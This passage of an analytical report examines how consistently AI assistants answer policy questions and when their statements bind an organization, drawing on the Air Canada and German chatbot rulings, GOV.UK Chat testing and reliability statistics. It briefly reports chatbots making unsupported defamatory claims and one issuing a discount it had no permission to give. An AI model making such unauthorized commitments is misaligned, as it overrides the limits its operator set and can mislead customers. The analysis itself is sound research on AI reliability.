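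Humanity's First Exam is more encouraging about recent progress. Family pass^4 rose from 49.7 percent for Claude Fable 5.1 to 73.7 percent for Fable 5.2, and from 83.4 percent for GPT-6 Astra to 92.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. These gains are compatible with the Princeton study's finding of slow progress, because family pass^4 rises with accuracy and the Princeton metrics are meant not to. The exam also has only single questions, which give an agent fewer chances to go wrong than a long task does. But the newest models in the Princeton study were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so its finding may not hold for their successors.

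The metric for paraphrases can hide changes on individual tasks, a weakness that matters for policy answers. It divides accuracy on reworded instructions by accuracy on the originals and caps the result at 1. An agent that gets 80 of 100 tasks right both times scores 1, even if rewording changed ten answers from wrong to right and ten others from right to wrong. Brittlebench, which varied the form of test questions, avoided this problem in its variance analysis by following each question across its versions.

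Rabanser and colleagues also answer the objection that consistency isn't always desirable. They agree that a brainstorming tool shouldn't produce the same ideas every time, and that an agent with only one way of doing a task may get stuck when something unexpected happens. Users of the metrics can therefore reweight them or leave some out. For an assistant that explains refund rules, this probably means ignoring variation in phrasing and search order but requiring it to state the same rule every time.

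### Questions without an answer key

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result, success or failure, each time it does a task, not whether its answers agree. Suppose the refund period is 60 days, and an agent tells one customer 30 days and another 90. Both answers are wrong, so the agent gets a perfect consistency score for that question. To detect the contradiction, a tester must compare the two answers with each other as well as with the answer key.

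Many questions to an organization have no answer key. The written policy may not cover the case, or a customer may ask where a company stands on a proposed law. Researchers cannot calculate pass^k or the Princeton accuracy ratios for these questions because nobody has decided what counts as success. The opinion experiments by Huang and colleagues and by Alali and colleagues show that researchers can measure consistency without a key by recording the stance of each answer and checking whether it changes. But those experiments covered public controversies, not the policies of a particular company.

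Changes between versions also get little attention. A leaderboard can show that Fable 5.2 scores higher than Fable 5.1, but the totals don't show negative flips, which are questions that the old version answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. Model names can be misleading. While DeepMind was preparing its exam, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so the researchers left the older model out of the results.

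The hardest thing to measure is whether two differently worded answers make the same commitment. One customer reads that "opened items can be returned within 30 days, subject to inspection", and another that "you have a month to send the kettle back". The second answer leaves out the inspection, and a month can be 31 days, but the answers sound alike and a judge might give both an 8 on the scale from no to yes. A long answer and a short one may also look very different but promise the same thing.

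A stance score can't settle this, because it reduces all the conditions in an answer to a single number. A tester could write a list of cases: the box is open, the kettle is scratched, it is day 31, the receipt is missing. For each answer, a judge would decide whether the customer is entitled to a refund in each case, or whether the answer leaves this open. Two answers make the same commitment on the listed cases if their results match in every one. The cases become another facet in the G study, and the interaction between case and wording shows which conditions tend to disappear when customers phrase the question differently.

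This method would need more than one judge, because relying on a single judge limits how reliable the scores can be. The organization would also have to decide how to score an answer that doesn't mention inspection. The omission might mean that there is no inspection or that the assistant left it out, and two careful readers could disagree about which.

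## When a chatbot's statement counts as the organization's own

Whether an assistant's answer commits the organization to anything depends on what the organization's position is and whom it has allowed to state it. The tests described so far don't measure this, because they compare the assistant's answers with each other or with an answer key.

### Positions and spokespersons

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organization can hold views of its own if it has procedures for forming them, acting on them and keeping them reasonably consistent. Simply counting its members' opinions may not work. Suppose three directors agree that the company should refund opened kettles only if the kettles are safe to resell and the company can afford the refunds:

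| Director | Safe to resell? | Affordable? | Refund? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each condition, but a majority also rejects the refund that follows from them. The directors need a procedure to resolve this, such as voting only on the conditions and accepting whatever follows.

A company's position is whatever it has decided through its procedures, usually in a written policy, and its assistant can state that position correctly or incorrectly. Averaging the assistant's answers doesn't establish the company's position, because the average may be a stance that nobody in the company holds.

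Kirk Ludwig explains in "Proxy Agency in Collective Action" (2014) how one person's words can count as a group's announcement. A spokesperson, like a referee, has a status because the people involved accept a rule that gives certain acts a certain meaning. When the spokesperson reads out a statement, the group has announced it, even though the other members have said nothing.

Jennifer Lackey's "Group Assertion" (2018) sets out conditions for a spokesperson's statement to count as the group's own. The spokesperson must intend to convey the information, have authority to speak on that subject, and be using that authority at the time. A group can therefore assert something that no individual member asserts. Whether a language model intends anything is disputed, so on a strict reading a chatbot could not be a spokesperson. But the company that put the chatbot on its website does intend to inform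 customers, and a company whose sign shows the wrong opening hours has still given customers the wrong hours.

Reliability is not one of these conditions. A careless press officer's mistake is still the company's announcement until somebody corrects it, while a customer's website doesn't commit the company to anything, even if it explains the refund policy perfectly. Authorization makes a statement the organization's own, and the organization can use reliability to decide whether giving that authorization is wise.

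### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's promise is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people traveling because of a death in the family. The chatbot said that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline did not accept requests after travel.

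Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for C$794.98 and C$845.38. An employee said by phone that the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way, but there is no evidence that they discussed applying afterward. Moffatt applied on November 17 and later sent Air Canada a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. A representative admitted that the answer contained "misleading words" but pointed to the link.

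Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

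The legal claim was negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements: the company owed the customer a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it made the statement negligently, the customer reasonably relied on it, and the customer suffered a loss as a result. Rivers found all five, and saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.

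He ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, a total of C$812.02. (The two ticket prices add up to C$10 more than the total he used, so the damages seem to be C$10 too low.)

The evidence of what the chatbot wrote was a single screenshot. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, and the conversation took place shortly before the release of ChatGPT, so the answer may have come from a fixed script. A script would have given everyone who asked the same wrong answer, making the chatbot perfectly reliable, but it would not have changed the ruling.

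Repeated tests could still have mattered for one element, negligence, which concerns the care a company takes. An airline that had asked the question in many wordings and checked the answers against its policy would have had some evidence of care. The case is also a weak precedent. Business Law Today acknowledges that it isn't a court decision, and the lawyer Barry Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, regards it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

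### Two German rulings

Two German courts have since dealt with AI statements about parties who never used the system. On August 6, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok replied to a user on X with a list of German institutions that supposedly depended heavily on state funding. The list included the campaign organization Campact, with the claim that a high share of its money came from federal funds. Campact denied receiving any government money, directly or indirectly, and xAI offered no evidence that it had.

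The Hamburg regional court banned xAI from repeating the claim and set a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG Hamburg, 2025). Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* classes the order as a preliminary injunction, a fast, provisional remedy. The court held that xAI, as operator of the Grok account, had adopted the statement as its own by presenting it there. It didn't matter that an AI had written it. The judges thought users would give Grok's claims particular weight because Grok described them as based on facts.

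The second case concerned the AI overviews that Google places above its search results. Two related publishing companies complained about the overview for a search that Google's autocomplete had suggested, which combined the name of their online shop with the German word for "scam". The overview began with "yes" and linked the companies to dubious practices and to unrelated firms. None of the pages it cited made that connection.

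LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, held Google responsible for its AI's output because only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms. The court granted most of the injunction and rejected Google's argument that it was merely displaying other people's information. The AI had summarized and evaluated the results in its own words, under its own headings, and had added claims that were not in the sources.

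| Ruling | Why the words count as the company's | Evidence of what the AI wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Resolution Tribunal | The chatbot is part of the airline's website | One screenshot |
| LG Hamburg | xAI adopted the words by presenting them on its account | One post |
| LG München I | The AI wrote a new statement, and Google offers and controls the AI | Overviews from three searches in three weeks |

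These rulings decide only who is responsible for a statement, and a company can be responsible without holding the view the statement expresses. Nobody in the Munich case suggested that Google's management had come to a conclusion about the two publishers. When Google invoked freedom of opinion, the judges gave its interest in expressing the overview less weight because an algorithm had produced it and it did not reflect a conviction that any person had reached.

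### Apparent authority

A company might still be bound by its chatbot's promise even if it never allowed the chatbot to make one. Agency law, which covers when one party can commit another, distinguishes two kinds of authority. Actual authority is what the company has permitted, and apparent authority is what the company's conduct leads a customer reasonably to believe it has permitted. For example, a shop that puts someone in uniform behind the counter can't easily tell a customer afterward that the employee had no power to agree on a price.

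*The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies this to a business whose chatbot issued a discount code without permission to negotiate. The customer placed a large order, paid a deposit and quoted the code. The owner refunded the deposit and canceled the order, so no court decided whether the discount was binding.

The customer's belief has to be reasonable and has to come from what the company did. A chatbot's assurance that it can approve discounts is not enough, but the company's decision to put the chatbot on its official support page may be. Someone who gets a chatbot to offer a car for a dollar would have trouble showing that they believed the company had agreed.

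Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, so that a company that would be bound by a contract its human agent signed is also bound when it uses software. But the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, says that a computer program can't be an agent and treats programs as tools of the people who use them. Rivers avoided this problem by treating the chatbot as part of a website. Either approach can make the company responsible, but only treating the chatbot as an agent naturally raises the question of what it had permission to say.

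Regulators may not care much about the distinction between a chatbot's statement and the organization's own. In KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise*, Katie Hass, director of Utah's consumer protection division, compares "the chatbot did it" to older excuses about a rogue salesperson and rejects it as a defense for deceptive practices.

Many disputes end before anyone has to choose a theory. Quinn, a chatbot at a BMW dealership in Toronto, offered a customer C$27,162.79 for his car. According to The Drive's *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* (2026), this was the amount the customer owed on the car, which the chatbot treated as the dealership's offer after a human employee's miscommunication. The dealership withdrew the offer, then honored it after media scrutiny, according to the OECD's *BMW Toronto AI Chatbot Offers Incorrect Buy-Back Price,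 Causing Customer Harm* (2026). Quinn might well have given the same figure if asked again, since the mistake was in the information it had.

### How much a disclaimer helps

Air Canada and Google both argued that people could have checked the answers by following the links provided. Rivers replied that customers shouldn't have to check one part of a website against another. Google also argued that users know they can't blindly trust AI output. The Munich judges accepted that this might be true, but held that whoever makes a statement isn't normally excused because readers could disprove it by further research. They compared the overview to a newspaper headline that makes a complete claim by itself. They added that if everyone had to check every link, the overview would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

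Both rulings leave open whether a disclaimer can work. The Munich overviews contained no warning that they might be unreliable. Air Canada said that the contract terms for its tickets protected it, but it never gave the tribunal the relevant text, so Rivers didn't decide whether those terms would have helped. A case with a prominent warning beside the answer would be harder to decide.

If customers knew that an assistant often contradicted itself, it would be less reasonable for them to rely on a single answer, so the company's legal position might improve as the assistant became less reliable. The Munich judges' point about usefulness is a good reply to this argument, because a company can't easily invite people to use a service for answers and then blame them for believing the answers.

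The UK government warns users of GOV.UK Chat that AI tools can confidently provide false information and tells them to double-check answers (*About GOV.UK Chat*, 2025). The Government Digital Service, which built the chatbot, had found in earlier tests that the government's reputation can work against such warnings. Some users believed that answers couldn't be inaccurate because they came from GOV.UK, according to its *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024). Others thought that only mistakes in their own questions could cause errors, or that they would notice any errors. The designers responded by explaining the risks when people first open the tool.

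The government also limits what the chatbot is for. The Government Digital Service's launch announcement, *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), states that the chatbot does not attempt to give advice. In Lackey's terms, its authority covers restating published guidance but not applying it to someone's case. But people sometimes ask about their own cases, as in the pensioner's question about having to return "my heating payment". LITRG tells users to take screenshots of the answers and reminds them that taxpayers remain responsible for complying with the rules.

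A public body may also be less bound by its statements than a company would be. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the US Supreme Court held that wrong advice from a government employee could not entitle a retiree to payments that the law didn't allow.

### What public bodies tested

GOV.UK Chat went through more testing than most public chatbots. The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes three initial phases of internal testing, in which experts rated the answers and colleagues tried to break the system. A dozen users then tried it, and after that the team invited 1,000 people to a pilot.

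Two larger pilots came next. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on the web, and the team scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the GOV.UK app, and the team reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions within the chatbot's scope. Accuracy rose from 76 percent in the earliest benchmark to 90 percent, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

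The same post lists reliability as one of the things the team measured. But the results under that heading are about whether people could trick the chatbot into giving harmful answers, which failed in all 508 attempts, and whether the system could cope with demand. Neither result measures how often the chatbot gives the same answer to a repeated question.

Two months later, the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) listed six criteria for evaluating the chatbot, including reliability, defined as "consistent performance and answers". The post gives no figure for reliability. It says the new instructions improved reliability by making the model cite the pages it used and stop inventing links, but an assistant could cite real pages every time and still give different answers.

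In the web pilot, some people phrased questions in ways the chatbot couldn't answer with confidence, and some of them got no answer. The developers then let it ask clarifying questions. They also report that searching by meaning handles varied phrasing well, though "some edge cases remain". These findings are useful, but they don't show how many people would get a different answer if they reworded their question.

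The government's transparency record, DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat* (October 2025), lists the measures in more detail. An AI judge scored factual precision, factual recall, relevance and how well answers stayed within the source pages, while people assessed accuracy, completeness and the quality of the interaction. None of these measures compares two answers to the same question. The team already has sets of user questions paired with ideal answers, so it could run each question several times, and in several wordings, at little extra cost. The record also names the model, a dated release of Claude Sonnet 4, so readers would know which version any such results cover.

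The accuracy figure that New York officials reported for the MyCity chatbot didn't measure consistency. Outsiders, first journalists and later the Comptroller's auditors, repeated questions and found that the answers changed.

American guidance for federal agencies treats consistency mainly as a benefit of automation. In *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022), the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, listed "enhanced consistency" among the possible benefits of chatbots and virtual assistants. It also warned that people may rely too much on guidance because it seems personalized. The recommendation drew on a qualitative study for ACUS, based on a review of agencies' activities and interviews with technology experts and lawyers. The study wasn't designed to measure how often a tool repeats an answer.

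It was sensible to expect consistency from scripted tools, where the same menu choices always lead to the same text, but that expectation doesn't hold for a language model that samples its words. ACUS's *Adoption of Recommendations* (2024) covers mechanisms to ensure the accuracy and consistency of guidance that officials write in reply to individual requests, along with how far people can rely on it. An agency with a generative chatbot could reasonably apply the same approach.

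### A human advice line for comparison

Organizations also let people speak for them without knowing how consistent those people are. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada (2025) made 167 test calls to the Canada Revenue Agency's telephone lines between February and May 2025. Agents answered general questions about individual tax accurately 17 percent of the time, and questions about business tax or benefits just over 54 percent of the time. Accuracy made up less than 9 percent of the score the agency used to evaluate its agents.

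These are accuracy figures, but they put a limit on one kind of inconsistency. If the chance of a right answer to a question is p, the chance that one of two independent answers is right and the other wrong is 2p(1 − p). For a given average accuracy a, the average of this over all questions is highest when every question has the same p. So no more than 2a(1 − a) of pairs can be split:

| Service | Accuracy | Most pairs that could be split between right and wrong |
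|---|---|---|
| GOV.UK Chat, all topics | 90% | 18% |
| Canadian agents, business tax or benefits | 54% | 50% |
| Canadian agents, individual tax | 17% | 28% |

The true share of split pairs could be anywhere from zero to the limit. It would be zero if GOV.UK Chat always failed on the same tenth of questions. The low figure for individual tax isn't reassuring, because at 17 percent accuracy both answers would be wrong in at least 69 percent of pairs, and two wrong answers could also contradict each other.

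The two countries' services answered different questions and the assessors used different standards, so the table doesn't show that a chatbot is better than a person. The British team counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published content, so many of the answers it marked inaccurate were partly right.

The Canadian agency also had a rule-based chatbot, Charlie, which gave correct information about a third of the time in the same audit, according to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025). A press release from the Conservative Party of Canada, then in opposition, says Charlie answered two of six questions correctly. With so few questions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 78 percent.

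The Canada Revenue Agency accepted the auditor's findings but pointed out in *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025) that it had evaluated over 100,000 calls in the previous fiscal year under its own quality program. Reviewing that many real calls can reveal common errors. But callers describe different circumstances, so it is hard to tell whether two answers differed because of the agents or the cases. Having test callers ask several agents the same question avoids this problem, and the method works equally well for a chatbot.

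### What the rulings leave out

In *Moffatt*, Rivers asked whether a person could reasonably rely on the answer in the screenshot. In the German cases, the judges asked whose statement it was and whether the company could support it. No judge in the three cases asked how often the system gave the same answer, so the rulings are not a demand for reliable AI. A company whose assistant gives a false answer once in a thousand conversations could lose the same case as a company whose assistant gives it every time, although the first company would face far fewer such cases.

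The Munich judges came closest to considering variation. Google showed that its overviews changed and that the ones in dispute no longer appeared. The judges held that the danger of repetition remained, because Google had not given a binding promise backed by a penalty and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the statements again. Google's evidence that the answers varied didn't help it, because the judges needed to know only whether the chance of repetition was above zero.

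The rulings don't show how often chatbots make errors either, because only disputes leave a record. To bring a dispute, a customer has to discover the error, have proof of what the chatbot wrote, and care enough to pursue it. Suppose one in twenty misled customers discovers the error, a quarter of those have proof, and a tenth of those with proof file a claim. There would then be one claim for every 800 misled customers, so a company with no claims could still have misled hundreds of people.

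The missing cases probably also differ from the recorded ones. Air Canada's chatbot, the BMW dealership's and the one that issued a discount code all offered customers too much, and the customers found out when the company refused to deliver. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone that they have no right to a refund, they may give up. New York's chatbot made this kind of error about housing vouchers, and reporters discovered it. Inconsistent answers are even harder to notice, because each customer normally sees only one.

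An organization can search its own records for inconsistent answers instead of waiting for complaints. According to DSIT, GOV.UK Chat's operators keep questions and answers for 12 months, so they could look for people who asked nearly the same thing and received different answers.

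## How reliable an agent should be before it speaks for an organization

None of the judges in these cases had to say how consistent an assistant must be, so an organization that wants an assistant to state its policies has to set its own requirement. It first needs to know which reliability figure the requirement should apply to.

### One answer or the average of many

Exam designers usually care about averages, and Brennan assumes that decisions about a candidate will depend on the mean score over all the questions. In his invented writing test, Φ is 0.68 for the average over three essay topics and two raters. The same variance components give only 0.39 for one essay and one rater, so a school that wants a dependable mark collects more essays.

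The reliability requirement should apply to a single answer, because that is what a customer gets and acts on, unless the assistant combines several answers before it replies. For the invented assistant, the testers got a Φ of 0.92 by averaging 25 answers per issue (five wordings on each of five versions), but a single answer has a Φ of 0.65 and a standard error of 1.48.

The gap can be much wider than this. In a simulation in the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter, a single graded response has a reliability of about 0.09, yet benchmarks with a hundred questions rank models stably. The Spearman–Brown formula explains how both can be true. If one response has reliability ρ, the average of K responses has

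**ρ(K) = K × ρ / [1 + (K − 1) × ρ]**

With ρ = 0.09 and K = 100, this gives 0.91. If the published reliability for an average of 25 answers is 0.90, the formula implies only about 0.26 for one answer. But the formula assumes that each answer's error is independent. The invented assistant's 25 answers share wordings and versions, so their errors cancel less, and the formula would put the reliability of a single answer at 0.32 instead of 0.65. An organization therefore needs the variance components, not just the reliability of an average.

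### Where 0.8 and 0.9 come from

Researchers often treat a reliability of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 as good enough. *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria* (Lance, Butts and Michels, 2006) traced these levels to a 1978 textbook by the psychologist Jum Nunnally. Nunnally accepted 0.70 in the early stages of research, to save time and energy, and 0.80 in basic research. For important decisions that depend on a person's exact score, he set 0.90 as the minimum and 0.95 as the desirable standard.

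Many later researchers remembered only the lowest number. Lance and colleagues found 90 citations of Nunnally's book in 11 journals from 2000 to 2004, and 40 of them were for a 0.70 cutoff. Most of those 40 concerned ordinary basic or applied research, for which Nunnally had wanted at least 0.80. Researchers have also applied Nunnally's levels in generalizability theory. *Inter-rating reliability of the Swiss easy-read integrated palliative care outcome scale*, a study of ratings of people with dementia, uses them to interpret Φ.

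Nunnally's reason for 0.80 is that basic researchers study correlations, which measurement error makes look weaker. If two measures each have a reliability of 0.80, a true correlation of 0.50 will appear as about 0.50 × √(0.80 × 0.80) = 0.40. Researchers can tolerate that, but the reasoning has little to do with a customer's question, because the customer isn't estimating a correlation.

Nunnally pointed out that even at a reliability of 0.90, the standard error is almost a third of the standard deviation of the scores (√0.10 = 0.32), and he found any error frightening when a lot depended on one score. But the standard deviation depends on which issues the testers pick. A Φ of 0.90 allows a standard error of 0.67 points with the invented assistant's issue variance of 4, and 1.33 points with a variance of 16. A company could therefore meet the 0.90 standard by testing more extreme policies,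 without changing the assistant's answers.

The conventional levels also don't depend on what the score is used for. If a customer only needs to know whether a refund is possible, the difference between 8 and 10 on the stance scale hardly matters, but the difference between 4 and 6 does.

### Distance from the cut

A cut score, λ, divides a scale into two decisions. On the invented stance scale it is 5. Brennan and Michael Kane proposed Φ(λ), the coefficient that Zhu calculated for an AI judge, in their 1977 article "An index of dependability for mastery tests", listed in Brennan and Liao (2020), *Generalizability Theory References*. It adds the squared distance between the cut and the overall average μ to the signal:

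**Φ(λ) = [σ²(i) + (μ − λ)²] / [σ²(i) + (μ − λ)² + σ²(Δ)]**

*Beyond classical metrics*, an article on physiological measures in psychology, suggests using this coefficient to choose thresholds that separate people with an anxiety disorder from healthy people. When the cut is at the mean, the added term is zero and Φ(λ) equals Φ. The invented assistant's average is 5, so its Φ(5) is 0.65. If the company's policies were more generous and the average were 8, Φ(5) would be (4 + 9) / (4 + 9 + 2.20) = 0.86. Scores would then usually be further from the cut, so errors would change fewer decisions.

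Φ(λ) is still one number for the whole list of issues, so it doesn't show what customers would experience on a particular issue. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard error of 1.48, an issue with a universe score of 5.5 is 0.5 / 1.48 = 0.34 standard errors from the cut, and about 37 percent of its observed scores would fall on the other side.

| Assistant's average position | Answers on the wrong side of 5 | Two customers on opposite sides |
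|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 37% | 47% |
| 6 | 25% | 38% |
| 7 | 9% | 16% |
| 8 | 2% | 4% |
| 9 | 0.35% | 0.7% |

"Wrong" here means only that an answer falls on the opposite side from the assistant's own average. The last column applies to two customers who use different wordings on different versions.

The chance of a misleading answer is about a hundred times higher for an issue with a universe score of 5.5 than for one with a score of 9, although the coefficient and the standard error are the same for both. If the company allows 1 percent of answers to fall on the wrong side of the cut, an issue's universe score has to be at least 2.33 × 1.48 = 3.4 points from the cut. With universe scores that average 5 and have a standard deviation of 2, only about three of the forty issues would qualify. The company therefore has to set the requirement separately for each issue.

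It also needs a separate standard error for each issue. Suppose an assistant answers a warranty question with a firm yes (10) nine times in ten and a firm no (0) one time in ten. Its average is 9, so the table suggests that 0.35 percent of its answers will be on the wrong side. The true figure is 10 percent. The table's estimate is too low because this issue has a standard error of 3 and its errors don't follow a bell curve.

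Lee and Harris recommend reporting reliability on the scale that people use for decisions, since converting scores to another scale can change the results substantially. Counting contradictory answers directly is therefore safer when customers want a yes or a no.

### How many trials a limit requires

If an assistant gives its usual answer 90 percent of the time, two customers who ask independently will get opposite answers with a probability of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 percent. To keep that probability below 1 in 1,000, the assistant would have to give its usual answer about 99.95 percent of the time.

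Verifying a rate like that takes a lot of testing. Suppose testers compare each answer with the written policy and find no contradictions in n independent trials. If the true rate of contradictions is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n**

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0. Ten clean answers are consistent with a contradiction rate of up to 26 percent, calculated exactly because the approximation is too rough for so few trials. Establishing a limit of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean answers, and a single contradiction raises the total number of answers required to about 4,700.

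An assistant can also meet the limit but fail the test. If its true rate is 1 in 2,000, half of what the company allows, it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a contradiction. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74 percent. The company should therefore plan a larger test that allows a few contradictions, or choose an assistant whose true rate is far below the limit.

Repeated runs of the same question don't count as independent trials. If a question confuses the assistant once, it is more likely to do so again. With m runs of each question and a correlation of ρ between the results of those runs, the usual correction is

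**effective trials = total trials / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]**

Suppose testers write 300 questions, run each ten times, and find a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same question. The 3,000 answers then count as 3,000 / 5.5 = 545 independent trials. If the answers contain no contradictions, the upper limit on the contradiction rate is about 3 / 545 = 0.55 percent, instead of the 0.1 percent that 3,000 independent trials would give. Even unlimited runs of these 300 questions would count as only 600 trials. The correction is exact for the variance of an average, but it is only a rough guide when there are no contradictions, because the correlation can't be estimated without them. The safest plan is to ask 3,000 different questions once each, ideally ones that real customers have sent.

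An error-prone judge weakens the result further. If the judge misses half of all contradictions, 3,000 answers with no detected contradictions support an upper limit of only 1 in 500 on the contradiction rate.

### Certifying a system from repeated answers

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) describes a method for certifying an agent's reliability without access to the model's internals. It combines self-consistency, which means asking a question several times and taking the most common answer, with conformal calibration, which uses past errors to give a guarantee about new cases.

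Suppose a company has 99 typical customer questions and someone who can recognize an acceptable answer to each. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the assistant each question ten times.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing and rank the groups by size.
3. Record the rank of the first acceptable answer. It is 1 if the most common answer is acceptable.
4. Divide the number of questions with rank 1 by the number of questions plus one.

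If 93 of the 99 questions have rank 1, the reliability level, as Mouzouni calls it, is 93 / (99 + 1) = 93 percent. It estimates how often the most common answer to a new question will be acceptable.

To get the guarantee, the company sorts the 99 ranks from smallest to largest. For a target of 90 percent, it uses the 90th rank, which here is 1, so the most common answer is enough. If a new question resembles the others, its rank is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions among them, so it has at least a 90 percent chance of being no higher than the 90th. For a target of 95 percent, the company uses the 95th rank, which might be 2. The system would then have to present its two most common answers, and possibly a flag that the right answer may not be among them.

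This works no matter how biased or inaccurate the assistant is, because a weak assistant gets a lower level and longer lists of answers. The critical assumption is exchangeability, which means the test questions and the new questions must be like random draws from one pool, answered by the same system. Unusually easy test questions or an update to the model would break this assumption.

Mouzouni tried the method with five models, all now superseded, on five benchmarks. The reliability level ranged from 66.5 percent for GPT-4.1-nano on MMLU to 96.8 percent for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The 95 percent lower bounds were 1.5 to 8.5 points below the estimates. The highest result is one of the least trustworthy, because GPT-4.1 judged its own answers on TruthfulQA without reference answers. GPT-4.1 reached 94.6 percent on grade-school math, where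 a program could check the final number.

The flag worked less well. Once the system has to present two candidates, it flags every question on which all ten answers agree, even when those answers are right. The flag appeared on 72 to 90 percent of GPT-4.1's test questions on three of the benchmarks, so it was little help in identifying which answers to doubt.

The method is a good way for an organization to estimate an assistant's overall reliability from a few hundred labeled questions, but it doesn't settle whether the assistant may speak on a particular issue. A reliability level of 95 percent could mean occasional errors on every policy or constant errors on one policy in twenty. The level also describes the most common of ten answers, so it applies to customers only if the assistant generates ten answers to each question and sends the most common one. Certifying an error limit of 1 in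 1,000 takes at least 999 labeled questions, and the most common answer to every one must be acceptable.

Using an AI judge to supply the labels can be risky. In the same study, a judge that saw each answer once, without a reference, approved 38 to 94 percent of the incorrect ones, depending on the model and benchmark. The judges that did so well in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment were given the verified solution. Testers should likewise give the judge the written policy.

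### Stakes, volume and correctability

A single limit for all issues would be too strict for some and too lax for others. The next table shows how a shop might set limits for three questions. The figures are invented, and the last column uses the 3 / n rule.

| Question | Times asked per year | Result of a wrong answer | Limit | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is gift wrapping free? | 5,000 | Brief annoyance | 5% | 60 |
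| Can I return an opened kettle? | 50,000 | Loss of about $40 | 1% | 300 |
| Is my recalled heater safe to use? | 500 | Possible fire | 0.1% | 3,000 |

Even a small error rate can affect many people when a question is asked often. At its limit, the kettle answer would mislead 500 customers a year, who could lose $20,000 in total. The heater answer would mislead one customer every two years, but a shop should look for something better than a sampled answer before accepting even that. Testing the heater answer on real messages would also require six years' worth of them. For rare, dangerous questions, it is more practical to take the decision away from the model.

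Answering many questions also makes some contradiction almost certain. If each answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong answer in 1,000 conversations is 63 percent, by the same reasoning as in pass^k. A company that answers tens of thousands of questions can't promise that its assistant will never contradict itself, so it also needs a way to find and correct mistakes.

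When an agent wrongly tells a customer they are entitled to something, the company can correct the mistake by paying the claim, as Air Canada had to in *Moffatt*. Wrongful denials are harder to correct because they often go unnoticed, so the limit on them should be stricter when the sums are similar. The company can relax that limit somewhat if staff regularly search the records for wrongful denials and contact the people affected before a deadline passes.

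### Measures that reduce variation in use

An assistant that misses its limit may still be usable if the way it answers is changed. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter distinguishes eliminating a source of variation from averaging over it. Keeping one model version eliminates variation between versions for as long as that version lasts, while combining several answers averages over the variation among them. The table shows how these measures would affect the invented assistant, using the same bell-curve calculation as before.

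| Measure | Main components it reduces | Standard error | Wrong side, average 5.5 | Wrong side, average 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.48 | 37% | 9% |
| Combine five runs of one wording | Run | 1.37 | 36% | 7% |
| Keep one model version | Version, issue × version | 1.14 | 33% | 4% |
| Combine five rewordings | Issue × wording, run | 1.08 | 32% | 3% |
| Keep one version and combine five rewordings | All of these | 0.51 | 16% | under 0.01% |

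For the rows with one version, the average position is just that version's position. Answers on an issue at 7 become very dependable when both measures are used together. On an issue at 5.5, about one answer in six is still on the wrong side, probably because the policy is unclear, and the company would do better to decide what its policy is.

**Voting over samples.** With yes-or-no answers, the assistant can take a vote instead of an average. If each answer is right 90 percent of the time, a majority of five independent answers is right 99.1 percent of the time. But if each answer is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right 32 percent of the time, so voting makes a common error more common. Mouzouni found that taking the most common of ten answers reduced GPT-4.1's error rate on grade-school math from 6.4 to 4.6 percent, but on MMLU only from 21.2 to 20.4 percent. The model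 must have made most of its MMLU errors repeatedly.

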